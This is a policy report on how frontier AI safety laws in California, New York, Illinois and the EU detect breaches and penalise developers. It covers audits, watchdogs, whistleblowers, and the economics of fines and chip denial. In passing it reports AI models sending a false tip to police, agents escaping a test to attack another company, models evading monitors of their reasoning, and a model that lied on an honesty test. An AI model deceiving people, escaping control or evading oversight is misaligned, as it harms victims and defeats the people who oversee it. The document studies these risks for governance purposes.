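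A self-report deserves most trust when it hurts the company that makes it, as OpenAI's did. The company volunteered the information, and the state used it in a lawsuit about six weeks later.

### Document requests and government tests

Investigators can request records that a published summary leaves out, such as test logs, minutes of the meeting that approved a release and emails that staff sent the night before. But they have to know what to ask for, and the company has to have kept it. The company may also provide little in response, as California alleges OpenAI did with the state's subpoenas.

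In a government evaluation, officials test the model themselves. This can show that a model has a dangerous capability, or that its safeguards fail, whatever the developer has claimed. It is a poor way to show that anyone broke a rule. If government testers get a model to explain how to make a nerve agent after its developer reported that it couldn't, the developer may have lied, or it may have tested honestly with a weaker method. Testing the finished model also can't show whether the right committee reviewed the results before launch.

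Since 2 August 2026, the EU's AI Office has been able to demand documents from the developers of the most capable models, run evaluations and request access to the models. But its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). If a serious evaluation took six people two months, and the staff did nothing else, the unit could finish 36 a year. That might cover the main releases, but it would leave nobody to retest updated models or investigate an incident.

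Hiring more people is hard because few have the skills, and AI companies want them too. One expert who wrote or advised on the Carnegie study of SB 53 that Ziosi worked on has since joined Anthropic, another has joined OpenAI, and a third has joined the California office that receives incident reports.

Most other governments are less equipped to detect breaches. The August 2026 survey by Schwab and colleagues covered twenty jurisdictions' rules on risk assessment, evaluation, prohibited conduct and incident reporting. Eleven had at least one provision in each of these four areas, but only five had more than one in each. Four-fifths of the public bodies involved got their mandates before governments began regulating general-purpose AI. The prohibitions concern uses of a system nearly four times as often as its capabilities, so the authorities usually have to wait for someone to misuse it.

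Almost none of the survey's evaluation bodies can act on their findings. Keeping testing and enforcement apart has some merit, because a developer may show more to testers who can't punish it. But testers without legal powers can work only if the developer invites them, and their findings may lead to nothing beyond a report. A sensible compromise is to keep the jobs separate but require testers to pass certain findings to the enforcer. The suspension of Claude Fable 5 came fairly close to this division of labour. One Commerce Department body tested the safeguards, and the department itself decided when to lift the order.

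### Employees and victims

Employees can reveal things that no test of a model would show, such as a bad result that a manager told the team to leave out. California and Illinois both protect some employees who do this. In Illinois, a developer may not punish a covered employee for disclosing a breach of the law, or a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. Large developers must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who made the report, and brief officers and directors every quarter.

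The protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who comes across a falsified result may not be covered. An anonymous reporter is also easy to identify when only five people have seen the result.

Much of what goes wrong inside a company may not clearly breach a rule. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* quotes Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as saying that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities". Karnofsky doesn't believe Anthropic made unreasonable decisions under this pressure. But only an insider could have described the pressure, and a whistleblower who reported it could not have pointed to a broken rule.

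Victims, by contrast, may see the harm without knowing its source. A company that has been hacked may be able to work out what the intruder took, but it will often struggle to tell whether the intruder was a person or an AI agent, let alone whose agent it was. The Philadelphia police had a false tip for more than two months before Anthropic told them that one of its models had sent it. Victims can therefore help mainly by establishing that something happened, and investigators then need the developer's logs to connect it to a model.

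### Outside watchdogs

Watchdogs compare what a company promised with what it published. They need no special access, but they can only catch breaches that public documents reveal. They can make a stronger case when the promise was precise.

A case from August 2025 was unusually clear. xAI's policy was not to deploy a model that lied more than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. A week later, by Gallagher's account, it released Grok Code Fast 1, which had scored 71.9%. AI Lab Watch, another watchdog, tracked the same policy, and Drew used the company's own documents to report the breach in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*. xAI replied that the limit didn't apply to a model built for coding. That defence is weak because a coding agent that deceives its user can do real damage.

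Google's case was less clear. In February 2026 it updated Deep Think, a reasoning mode of its Gemini 3 model, and the mode's score on one reasoning benchmark rose to 84.6%, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google's framework calls for new risk evaluations after "a material increase in performance". A spokesperson told the Midas Project, the non-profit watchdog Gallagher wrote for, that Deep Think ran on the older model, so the existing evaluations applied. The spokesperson later said Google had also done further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own documentation, which made Midas suspect that users had been getting the new model since the update. Outsiders can't settle this because they can't see which model they are using.

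In the same month, Midas accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required for a model with High cyber capability. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's reply that the wording was "ambiguous" and that the extra safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently over long periods, which OpenAI believed it could not. But according to Gallagher, the company also says it has no robust way to measure the ability on which this exemption depends. Both sides agreed on what had happened but disagreed about what the rule meant, and no independent body could decide between them before the release.

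### OpenAI's missing risk tiers

In September 2026, Midas made the broader allegation that OpenAI had broken SB 53 at least three times by publishing a framework with risk tiers and then releasing models without assigning them a tier.

In its Frontier Governance Framework, published in May, OpenAI names four categories of risk and says it estimates them using risk tiers "where appropriate and practicable". Later it says, without that qualification, that when it decides whether to accept a model's remaining risk, "we review the risk tiers for each systemic risk category". OpenAI also says it publishes details of its assessments when a model launches, in system cards (the safety reports that accompany new models) or elsewhere, but it doesn't expressly promise to publish the tiers themselves.

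The evidence is what the system cards omit. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) describes the cards for the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. None of them mentions the tiers or has a section that corresponds to any of the four categories.

OpenAI replied that it was "confident" it had complied. It had assessed the models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach, and it said the newer document explained how its practices fit particular regulations. Midas answered that the older framework contains no assessment of loss of control, the danger that the summer's incidents had made most pressing.

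The two frameworks overlap a good deal, so the accusation is stronger for some categories than for others.

| Category | Tiers in the May framework | Nearest assessment in the older framework |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Three, described as measurable thresholds | Cybersecurity, with very similar levels |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Three, based on biological and chemical threats | Biology and chemistry, with very similar levels |
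| Harmful manipulation | None described; the approach is "exploratory" | None |
| Loss of control | Three; "exploratory" except for self-improvement | Self-improvement only |

For cyber offence, the complaint is close to a technicality, because OpenAI published a finding that Astra was Critical, and the top cyber tier has almost the same description. For manipulation, there were no described tiers to assign. OpenAI could call that category impracticable for now, and the framework says that monitoring after release may suit it better than testing beforehand.

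The serious issue is loss of control, which the framework lists among the risks whose severity and probability OpenAI currently estimates. The framework describes three tiers for this risk. One sign of the middle tier is that a model can reliably evade detection, including by people who monitor its written reasoning. Readers of the system cards can't tell whether OpenAI thought Astra had reached that tier. The company did publish relevant evidence. For example, Astra never attacked the surrounding systems in tests modelled on the Hugging Face attack. That evidence suggests OpenAI took the danger seriously, but it doesn't replace the assessment the framework describes.

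If OpenAI assigned the tiers but kept them private, it followed that part of its framework but may still have published too little, because SB 53 requires a summary of the assessments and their results. If it never assigned them, it would have to argue that assigning them was inappropriate or impracticable. A watchdog can't find out which it was because it has no power to demand documents, but an official with that power could probably do so in an afternoon by asking for the internal assessments of three models.

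California does not appear to have published any finding on the allegation. Attorney General Rob Bonta's November suit against OpenAI concerns public nuisance and unfair business practices, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). A ruling against the company on those grounds would not necessarily resolve whether OpenAI had to assign the tiers.

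### The Illinois audit and the California register

From 1 January 2028, Illinois will require large frontier developers to commission a yearly outside audit. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) describes this as the first such requirement in the United States. The law gives auditors access to all the material they reasonably need, so an auditor could have settled the argument about the risk tiers.

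The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", which includes experience employing or contracting people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other. The developer pays for the audit but can't make the fee depend on the result. An auditor who finds little wrong may still be more likely to get next year's contract, which is a familiar weakness of financial auditing.

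The developer may also set security rules, such as requiring auditors to read documents on its premises and forbidding them to take notes or remove copies. These rules are understandable when the documents describe how to steal a model, but they slow careful work.

Two law firms disagree about what the auditor checks. Latham & Watkins describes an audit of compliance with the whole Act, while Morrison Foerster describes one limited to the framework requirements. On the narrower reading, an auditor might not check whether the developer reported incidents on time.

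The audit report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", describe any material deviations and the reasons for them, and assess the company's internal controls. It must also explain the auditor's methods and conflicts of interest and be signed by the lead auditor. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive a redacted copy. The developer keeps the full text for as long as the model is in use and for five years afterward, so officials who want to read the redacted passages will have to ask for them.

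The audits most likely start in 2028 because the duty to publish and follow a framework begins in Illinois on the same day. An earlier audit would have had no framework to check under Illinois law. The delay also gives the auditing profession time to form. Latham & Watkins expects few candidates at first, because financial auditors may not understand AI safety and safety researchers may lack audit experience or the necessary independence. The wait is still long, given that California has required large developers to follow published frameworks since January 2026.

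California has instead started with the auditors. In September 2026, Governor Newsom signed AB 1405, which creates a register of them. Under the bill's 2025 text, auditors had to enrol with the state's Government Operations Agency before carrying out certain audits, and the public could report misconduct by enrolled auditors. A register makes it easier to find auditors and learn about bad ones. For now, though, the register does not require any audits, which would take another law.

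### Following a framework and having a good one

A compliance audit establishes whether a developer did what it said it would do, but not whether those steps would prevent a disaster. Suppose a company's framework says that staff will ask each model 50 questions about dangerous pathogens and release it if it refuses at least 40. An auditor can confirm that the latest model refused 41. The company has followed its framework, but the model might still help a determined person who rephrases the questions it refused.

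Gallagher thinks this has already happened. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to comply with the law. By Gallagher's account, it defines risk tiers but attaches no binding safeguards to them, while the more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy remained voluntary. An auditor would probably find that Anthropic had complied, because the framework requires so little.

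Gallagher's remedy is to have someone other than the AI companies write the standards. In American accounting, an expert non-profit supervised by a federal regulator writes the rules that auditors apply to companies. Dean Ball, a policy analyst who has since joined OpenAI, has argued that SB 53's lack of prescription may be a strength, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to know the best standards. His argument is a good reason to keep technical standards out of a statute, but it has less force against an expert body, which could revise them every few months.

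Researchers have tried to score both compliance and adequacy, but the fullest studies predate 2026 and are now partly out of date. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scores compliance by comparing 16 companies' public disclosures with a detailed scoring guide based on eight promises from 2023. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, but the average was only a little over half. The average for protecting model weights from theft was 17%. That figure may be low partly because companies with excellent security have good reasons not to describe it.

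*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the adequacy of 12 companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, Cohere lowest with 8%, and the median was 18%. The scores don't measure whether the companies followed their frameworks. Several companies have since rewritten theirs, so the ranking may have changed, but the low scores suggest that a company with a perfect compliance audit at the time might still have managed its risks inadequately.

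More precise frameworks would help with both problems. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) credits Anthropic with a comparatively detailed framework and a commitment to outside audits, but recommends that it replace its qualitative thresholds with quantitative, risk-based ones. Auditors can check a numerical threshold, and outside experts can debate whether it is the right one. But developers may aim only to meet the threshold. After the argument about its coding model, xAI released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49% on the honesty test, just inside the 50% limit.

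### When penalties discourage reporting

Detection depends heavily on what developers volunteer, so a penalty can backfire by making them volunteer less. SB 53 doesn't punish a company merely for having an incident, but an honest report may reveal that it broke its own framework, and the company can be penalised for that breach.

Suppose the penalty for the underlying breach is *F*, the extra penalty for concealing it is *N*, and the authorities have a chance *d* of finding out without a report. If the developer reports, the authorities waive a share *r* of the first penalty. A developer that cares only about penalties will report when

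(1 − *r*)*F* < *d*(*F* + *N*).

If the penalties for a breach and for concealing it are both $1 million, and the chance of discovery is 10%, silence has an expected cost of $200,000, while reporting costs $1 million without a waiver. To make reporting cheaper, the authorities would have to waive more than 80% of the breach penalty or raise the chance of discovery above 50%. Tripling the breach penalty strengthens the incentive to stay silent, because reporting then costs $3 million and silence only $400,000. Raising the concealment penalty helps, but if nothing else changed, it would have to exceed $9 million to make reporting cheaper.

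Real companies also care about their reputations and their staff's consciences, so some will report anyway. The calculation still suggests that a legislature should punish concealment much more heavily than the breach itself and fund the other channels of detection, since companies have more reason to report a breach that is likely to be discovered anyway.

Aviation has dealt with this problem for half a century. In December 1974 an airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport hit a mountain after its crew descended too early, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake about six weeks before, and United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached the crew that crashed. The FAA set up a confidential reporting scheme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences. In 1976 NASA, which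 has no power to punish pilots, took over collecting the reports.

NASA removes the names before it shares what it has learned. A pilot who reports within ten days can also avoid a fine or suspension, even if the FAA learns of the violation in some other way, though the FAA can still record that the violation took place. The protection doesn't cover deliberate violations, crimes, accidents, or pilots whom the FAA has found in violation within the previous five years.

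Anonymity would work badly for AI developers because there are so few of them. A report that several hundred agents had escaped from a test and attacked another company would reveal which developer wrote it. The FAA's separate programme for airlines and other companies is a closer model. An airline that discovers it has inadvertently broken a rule can usually avoid a fine if it tells the FAA before the agency finds out, stops the violation immediately and carries out a repair plan that the FAA accepts. Under a similar rule, a developer that found and reported a gap in its monitoring could avoid a penalty, but one that knowingly released a model after a failed test could not.

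## Sanctions: what breaking a rule costs

Under California's SB 53, a large developer that violates its own safety framework by releasing a model after a failed test faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million. Whether that would deter a company depends on how much it stands to gain from the release, how likely it is to have to pay, and what else it would lose.

### What a sanction can take

A fine is the easiest sanction to write into a statute, since legislators only have to agree on a number. Its weakness is that a company can pay it without interrupting its work. The model stays on sale, the managers who approved it may well keep their jobs, and the shareholders bear the cost.

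Losing permission to sell a model usually costs a company much more than a fine. A company with $50 billion in yearly revenue that earns a fifth of it from its newest model would lose about $27 million for each day that model was off the market. The American controls on Claude Fable 5 lasted 18 days, which at that rate would mean a loss of nearly $500 million. Withdrawing a model also stops customers from misusing it, which a fine doesn't do. The EU can also order a model off the market, as the strongest in a series of measures.

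The Fable 5 order was not strictly a sanction, because nobody had established that Anthropic had broken a rule. *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* (Ramzanali and Lenhart, 2026) describes a similar case in which the White House reportedly pressed OpenAI to limit a release. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* (2026) calls the Fable 5 order "a bad idea applied badly". Whatever its merits as a precaution, the order was a poor deterrent because it didn't show other developers what conduct to avoid.

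A sanction can also restrict how a company runs its business. In February 2018, after Wells Fargo staff had opened millions of accounts without customers' permission, the US Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing beyond its size at the end of 2017. The bank had to improve its management before it could grow again, which took more than seven years. A court could similarly cap the computing power a developer uses for training, or make it accept an outside monitor. Such an order deals with the cause of the breach, but somebody competent has to supervise it. In its suit against OpenAI, California is seeking court-ordered changes as well as money.

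Two other sanctions work through outsiders. A government can cut off something the company needs, such as the advanced chips it uses to train its models. Or it can publish a finding that the company broke the law and leave customers, investors and employees to react. Publication costs the government very little, but officials can't control how much the company will lose.

### The maximum fines

The three American state laws set fines in fixed dollar amounts, while the EU's AI Act sets them as a share of the company's worldwide turnover. The table's entries for the American laws come from the statute text in California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* and a comparison by the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). The New York and Illinois penalties are not yet in force.

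| Law | Maximum fine | Who enforces it | Daily penalty | Can private people sue under it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | Attorney General, in court | None | Only certain employees, over retaliation or gagging |
| New York, RAISE Act, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney General | $1,000, for failing to file or correct a disclosure statement | No |
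| Illinois, from January 2027 | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | Attorney General | $1,000, for failing to file or correct a disclosure statement | No |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | European Commission | None in the Act | No right to sue in the Act |
| EU AI Act, banned practices | 7% of worldwide turnover or €35 million, whichever is higher | Mostly national authorities | Left to national law | No right to sue in the Act |

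California's SB 53 lets the safety employees it protects sue a developer that punishes them for a disclosure, and they can seek attorney's fees and a court order against the company. New York's law has no whistleblower provisions, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. Illinois's new Act gives nobody a right to sue, but LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) records that the same bill also amended the state's existing Whistleblower Act. A punished employee could probably sue under that older law.

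SB 53 penalises a developer for four failures: not publishing or sending a required document, making a prohibited false statement, not reporting an incident, and not following its own framework. It does not penalise causing harm, so a developer whose model contributed to a hundred deaths would owe nothing under this section if it had followed a weak framework and filed its report on time. The law also exempts false statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances.

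The penalty applies "per violation", but the section doesn't define how to count violations. The Midas Project's complaint about missing risk tiers alleges at least three violations by OpenAI, one for each release. The maximum penalty for three violations would be $3 million. If a court counted each of the four risk categories in each release separately, the maximum would be $12 million. Prosecutors can sometimes raise a low cap considerably by counting this way, but a developer can't know in advance whether a court will agree.

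The American figures are low because legislators bargained them down. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have set its steepest penalties at up to 10% of the model's training compute cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. For a model that took $1 billion of computing, the maximums would have been $100 million and $300 million. Supporters of SB 53 cut its maximum penalty from $10 million in an earlier draft to $1 million to meet opponents' concerns, according to the California Assembly committee. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The amendment signed in March 2026 brought it much closer to California's law, which IAPP's *The new frontier* calls the "Sacramento Effect".

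Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) lists New York's penalty for repeat violations, which is $2 million higher than California's, among the main remaining differences between the two states' laws. Illinois copied New York's higher penalty. Fisher Phillips' *Strict AI Safety Rules Coming to Illinois* (2026) reports that Attorney General Kwame Raoul, who will enforce the Illinois law, said at the signing that "one could argue that $3 million is not enough" but called it a beginning.

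American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) makes a respectable case for light duties, arguing that mandated transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. But light duties can still carry heavy penalties. A company can publish an accurate report at little expense, and if it does, it will never pay the fine, however large.

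Europe's two-part formula is meant to work for companies of different sizes. The fixed amount and the percentage are equal at a turnover of €500 million, where 3% is €15 million and 7% is €35 million. Below that turnover, the fixed amount is higher, so a start-up with a dangerous model and almost no sales could still face a substantial fine. Above it, the maximum rises with turnover. When the Commission fines the provider of a general-purpose model, it must consider how serious the breach was and how long it lasted.

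A daily penalty, if it is large enough, gives a company a reason to stop breaking a rule, which a single fixed fine does not. The $1,000 daily penalty in New York and Illinois adds up to $365,000 over a year and applies only to disclosure statements. The EU's Digital Markets Act, which covers the largest online platforms, lets the European Commission impose periodic payments of up to 5% of average daily turnover. For a company with annual turnover of $50 billion, that is almost $7 million a day.

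### When a fine deters

The economist Gary Becker set out the standard theory of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment: An Economic Approach* (1968). He later said he thought of it when he was late for a student's examination at Columbia University. He weighed the price of a parking garage against the chance of a ticket and the size of the fine, and parked illegally on the street.

In its simplest form, a company that cares only about profit obeys a rule when

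*pF* > *G*,

where *p* is the chance that it ends up paying, *F* is the fine and *G* is what it gains from the breach. The left side is the expected penalty. A fine of $10 million with a one-in-ten chance of payment deters no better than a certain fine of $1 million, at least for a company that doesn't mind risk.

A hypothetical developer with $50 billion in annual turnover could finish a required biological-weapons test, or skip it, release its model early and earn an extra $500 million in profit.

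| Maximum fine | Amount | Equivalent in turnover | Chance of paying needed to deter |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | $1 million | About 10 minutes | No chance is high enough |
| New York or Illinois, repeat violation | $3 million | About half an hour | No chance is high enough |
| EU, general-purpose models (3%) | $1.5 billion | 11 days | More than 33% |
| EU, banned practices (7%) | $3.5 billion | 26 days | More than 14% |

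The Californian fine fails even if the company is certain to pay it, because the company still comes out $499 million ahead. Better detection can't fix this. Under the EU's 3% rule it can, since the expected penalty exceeds the gain once the chance of paying is above one third. (The row for banned practices is there to show the effect of a larger fine. Skipping a test is not a banned practice.)

A one-third chance of paying is harder to reach than it may seem, because the company pays only if officials discover the breach, prove it and win the appeal. If the chances of these steps are 60%, 70% and 80%, the overall chance is 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.8, or just under 34%, which is barely enough to deter the company. If any one of the three chances falls by a few percentage points, the early release becomes profitable again.

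The calculation also assumes that the regulator imposes the maximum fine. The EU's data-protection law allows fines of up to 4% of turnover. The largest in the law's first five years was €1.2 billion, which Ireland's regulator imposed on Meta in May 2023. It was about 1.1% of Meta's revenue for the previous year, or a little over a quarter of the maximum. If the Commission fined the invented company the same fraction of its own maximum, the company would pay roughly $420 million. It would then profit from the breach even if the fine were certain.

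Delay weakens a fine further. A company that could earn 10% a year on its money would value a $1.5 billion fine due in four years at about $1 billion today. The chance of paying would then have to be nearly 50% for the fine to deter the breach. Regulators can offset the delay by charging interest or by adding the profits of the breach to the fine.

The gain is the hardest number to estimate, and in AI it could be much larger than $500 million. Executives who believe that releasing first will win them a market for years might put the gain at $5 billion, and no fine in the table exceeds that. A rule that deters a company under ordinary commercial pressure may therefore fail to deter it in a close race, when the temptation to skip a test is strongest.

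To deter the $500 million breach when the chance of payment is 10%, a legislature would need to set the fine above $5 billion, a tenth of the company's turnover, or keep the 3% maximum and fund enough inspectors to raise the chance above one third. Becker's theory treats the two as substitutes. A larger fine looks cheaper because it needs no staff, but a judge may be reluctant to impose a ruinous fine for a missed test, so raising the fine (*F*) can lower the chance that the company pays it (*p*). Spending on detection avoids this problem.

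### What a company loses besides the fine

Real companies have more to lose than the fine. If *L* is the cost of lost customers, departing staff and lawsuits, and *q* is the chance that the breach becomes public, the condition becomes

*pF* + *qL* > *G*.

The first term hardly matters when the fine is $1 million. If the public has an even chance of learning about the breach, the other losses would have to reach about $1 billion, or 2% of the invented company's turnover, to outweigh a $500 million gain. Losses that large are plausible after a serious scandal, but unlikely for a missing paragraph in a safety report.

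Research on other industries suggests that the threat of a damaged reputation protects some victims much better than others. *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books* (Karpoff, Lee and Martin, 2008) studied 585 American companies that regulators had pursued for misstating their accounts. The companies' reputational losses averaged about seven and a half times their total legal penalties. By contrast, *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) found that companies that had broken pollution laws lost about as much market value as they paid in legal penalties, so little or nothing was lost to reputation.

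This is probably because investors in a fraudulent company are its victims and will demand better terms next time, whereas a polluter's victims are often strangers who buy nothing from it. AI developers face both situations. A business whose confidential files leak through a model can switch to another provider, so the developer has a strong commercial reason to prevent leaks. Most victims of a biological attack, however, would not be customers. Reputation is therefore probably weakest as a deterrent for the catastrophic risks that the state laws were written to address, although a disaster on that scale might turn the whole public against the company.

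Staff have more influence in AI than in most industries because a few hundred researchers can be essential to a laboratory, and rivals will hire them at once. If many would resign over a falsified test, that threat could outweigh any fine in American law. But that depends on what they learn and how they feel about their own shares in the company.

Lawsuits can also cost far more than $1 million. Private individuals cannot collect the penalties in the state laws, but someone injured by a model may still be able to sue under ordinary law. California's attorney general can seek separate penalties for unfair competition. A public finding that a developer broke SB 53 might make such cases easier to win. If so, the small fine would matter mainly as an official record of the breach.

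All these losses fall on the company as a whole, but particular people decide on a release. An executive whose bonus depends on this quarter's launch may accept a risk that is bad for shareholders over five years. The company could correct this by withholding the pay of whoever approved a release that broke the rules, but none of the fines in the table requires it to.

### Evidence from paper mills and hazardous waste

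Fines change what companies do, at least in industries where researchers can measure the result. In *Regulator Reputation, Enforcement, and Environmental Compliance*, Jay Shimshack and Michael Ward (2005) compared water pollution violations at large American pulp and paper mills across states and over time to see what happened after regulators imposed a fine.

In the year after a fine, the statewide violation rate fell by about two thirds. The other mills improved almost as much as the one that was fined. The fine seems to have raised their estimate of *p* by convincing them that the regulator would act. Enforcement measures that cost the mills no money had no detectable effect.

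In a later paper, *Enforcement and Over-Compliance* (2008), Shimshack and Ward found that fines also led mills already within their limits to pollute less. A mill can't control its discharges perfectly, so a manager who fears a fine will leave a wider margin below the limit. AI developers are similarly uncertain about how a model will behave, and might respond by testing more than the rules require.

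Larger fines have had less dramatic effects. In 1991 the US Environmental Protection Agency raised its penalties for hazardous-waste violations, in some cases tenfold. Sarah Stafford (2002), in *The Effect of Punishment on Firm Compliance with Hazardous Waste Regulations*, found that violations fell, but by much less than the penalties had risen. Many companies presumably still thought an inspection was unlikely.

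The paper-mill result probably carries over to AI in direction but not in size. American mills have to measure their discharges and report them regularly, so the regulator already knew about most violations and only had to decide whether to act. An AI regulator may never hear of a skipped test. The mills could also reduce pollution with well-understood equipment at a predictable cost, and a mill gained little by breaking its limit for a month. An AI developer might gain hundreds of millions of dollars from a violation, and it has no comparable way to make a model reliably safe.

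The effect on other companies might be even stronger in AI, however. The handful of frontier developers have lawyers who read the same statutes, and all of them would study the first fine closely, so the first case under any of these laws matters well beyond the money involved. A regulator that starts with a breach that is easy to prove, even a minor one, can raise every developer's estimate of the chance of being fined, while losing an ambitious case will lower that estimate.

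### When a fine becomes a price

A small fine can increase the behaviour it is meant to deter. Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini tested this in 1998 at ten private day-care centres in Haifa, Israel, and reported the results in *A Fine Is a Price* (2000). Parents were supposed to collect their children by 4 p.m., and a teacher had to stay behind if they were late.

For four weeks the researchers only counted late arrivals. In the fifth week, six of the centres introduced a fine of 10 shekels, a little under $3, for each child whose parents were more than ten minutes late. The other four centres changed nothing and served as a comparison. Late arrivals at the six centres rose over the next few weeks and settled at about twice their earlier level, but didn't rise at the other four. The six centres abolished the fine in the seventeenth week, but parents went on arriving late about as often as they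 had under it.

Gneezy and Rustichini offer two explanations. One is that parents had felt they were imposing on the teacher's kindness, and the fine turned the extra care into a service they could buy. The other is that parents hadn't known what would happen if they were often late, and might have feared that the centre would expel their child. They learned from the small fine that the consequence was small.

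The second explanation applies more easily to companies. A developer that doesn't know how California might punish it may behave cautiously. Once its lawyers confirm that the maximum fine is $1 million, the developer can include that sum in the launch budget. The first explanation is also somewhat plausible, because engineers who would refuse to break a safety promise may be less shocked by a plan to "accept the regulatory cost". If the day-care result holds here, repealing the fine later would not bring back the old attitude.

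The experiment at ten day-care centres is a better argument against trivial fines than against large ones, and it doesn't show that fines generally backfire. The fine was tiny, it fell on parents rather than managers, and it replaced a sense of obligation that a company may not have felt in the first place. Fines deterred the paper mills, as expected.

A fine works as a price only if the company can carry on after paying it. A driver can't buy an illegal parking space by paying the fine if the city also tows the car. An AI law can have the same effect by combining a fine with an order to withdraw the model until the company completes the missing test. New York and Illinois go part of the way by tripling the maximum fine for later violations. California's fine is closer to a price, because its maximum is the same for the tenth violation as for the first.

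### Harm larger than the company

A company can't pay more than it has, however large the fine. The legal economist Steven Shavell called this the "judgment proof" problem. It matters most for the extreme harms that frontier AI laws address.

Suppose a developer has assets of $30 billion, and releasing its model carries a 1% chance of a disaster that does $300 billion in damage. The expected harm is $3 billion, but the company can lose no more than its $30 billion, so its own expected loss is only $300 million. Now suppose a $1 billion safeguard would remove the risk entirely. The public would want the company to buy it, because it prevents $3 billion in expected harm, but a company that looked only at its own losses would refuse.

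Raising the fine or the damages has no effect here, because bankruptcy caps what the company pays at $30 billion. A small company has an even weaker incentive. If its assets were $1 billion, its expected loss would be $10 million, though the danger to everyone else would be the same.

*Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) compares making people pay after they cause harm with setting rules they must follow beforehand. Shavell argued that payment afterwards works better when the company understands its risks better than a regulator could, and that it saves administrative work because courts deal only with accidents that happen. Rules beforehand work better when the company couldn't pay for the full harm, or when victims might never manage to sue it.

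Developers of frontier AI know their models far better than any agency does, which favours making them pay after harm occurs. But a catastrophe could exceed the assets of any developer, and victims may be unable to trace an attack to a particular model. For ordinary harms such as a leaked customer file, payment afterwards may be enough. For a pandemic or an attack on a power grid, Shavell's argument supports a gate before release and a penalty for passing it without permission. This penalty can deter because it applies before a disaster, while the company is still solvent.

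Compulsory insurance is another partial remedy. American nuclear plants must carry $500 million of private insurance for each site, and after an accident all the operators contribute to a shared pool that brings the total to about $16 billion. An AI insurer would have a reason to inspect developers and charge the careless ones more. But it would also need to estimate the chance of events that have never happened, and might exclude them from the policy.

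The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes a different way round the limit in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Courts would add punitive damages after smaller accidents to cover the harm that a possible catastrophe would have caused beyond what the company could pay. In the example above, that harm is $270 billion, so a 1% chance of it is an expected loss of $2.7 billion. If a related small accident has a 10% chance of happening, a court would have to add $27 billion to the damages for that accident to give the company the right incentive.

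The company could just about pay that. But if the small accident did $100 million of damage, the punitive award would be 270 times as large, and the US Supreme Court has indicated that awards of ten times the actual damage or more will rarely be constitutional. The judge would also have to estimate the chance of a disaster from very little evidence. Weil's idea gives companies a reason to worry about warning signs, but American courts would probably need new legislation to apply it fully.

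### Denying chips

If a company cannot pay a fine, a government could instead take away its means of building dangerous models. Training a frontier model requires large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. In *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, Belfield (2024) proposed making access to these chips depend on obeying safety rules. The proposal is not current law.

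National governments would let a developer build up a very large stock of the newest chips only if it gave notice of its training runs and, in time, accepted audits of its data centres. A developer that refused could not legally gather enough chips for a frontier training run. A "Secure Chips Agreement" between countries, modelled on the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would limit imports of advanced chips to states with properly supervised developers. An international agency would check the supervision.

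Belfield argues that AI chips are in one respect easier to control than nuclear materials, because many steps in making them depend on only one to three companies. Goods on the international list of sensitive nuclear equipment each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers. To enforce the scheme, governments would give each chip an identity number, record its owners and carry out random audits. An auditor might also send a chip a cryptographic puzzle at an unpredictable moment. A late answer might mean the chip was busy with training that its owner hadn't declared.

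Denying a developer new chips would hurt it more than most fines could. If the leading companies double their computing power every year, one that buys no new chips for a year ends up with half as much as a rival that started level. The company can't buy more chips to catch up unless it finds an illegal supplier. Other developers could also see the sanction working, because a stalled data centre is hard to hide.

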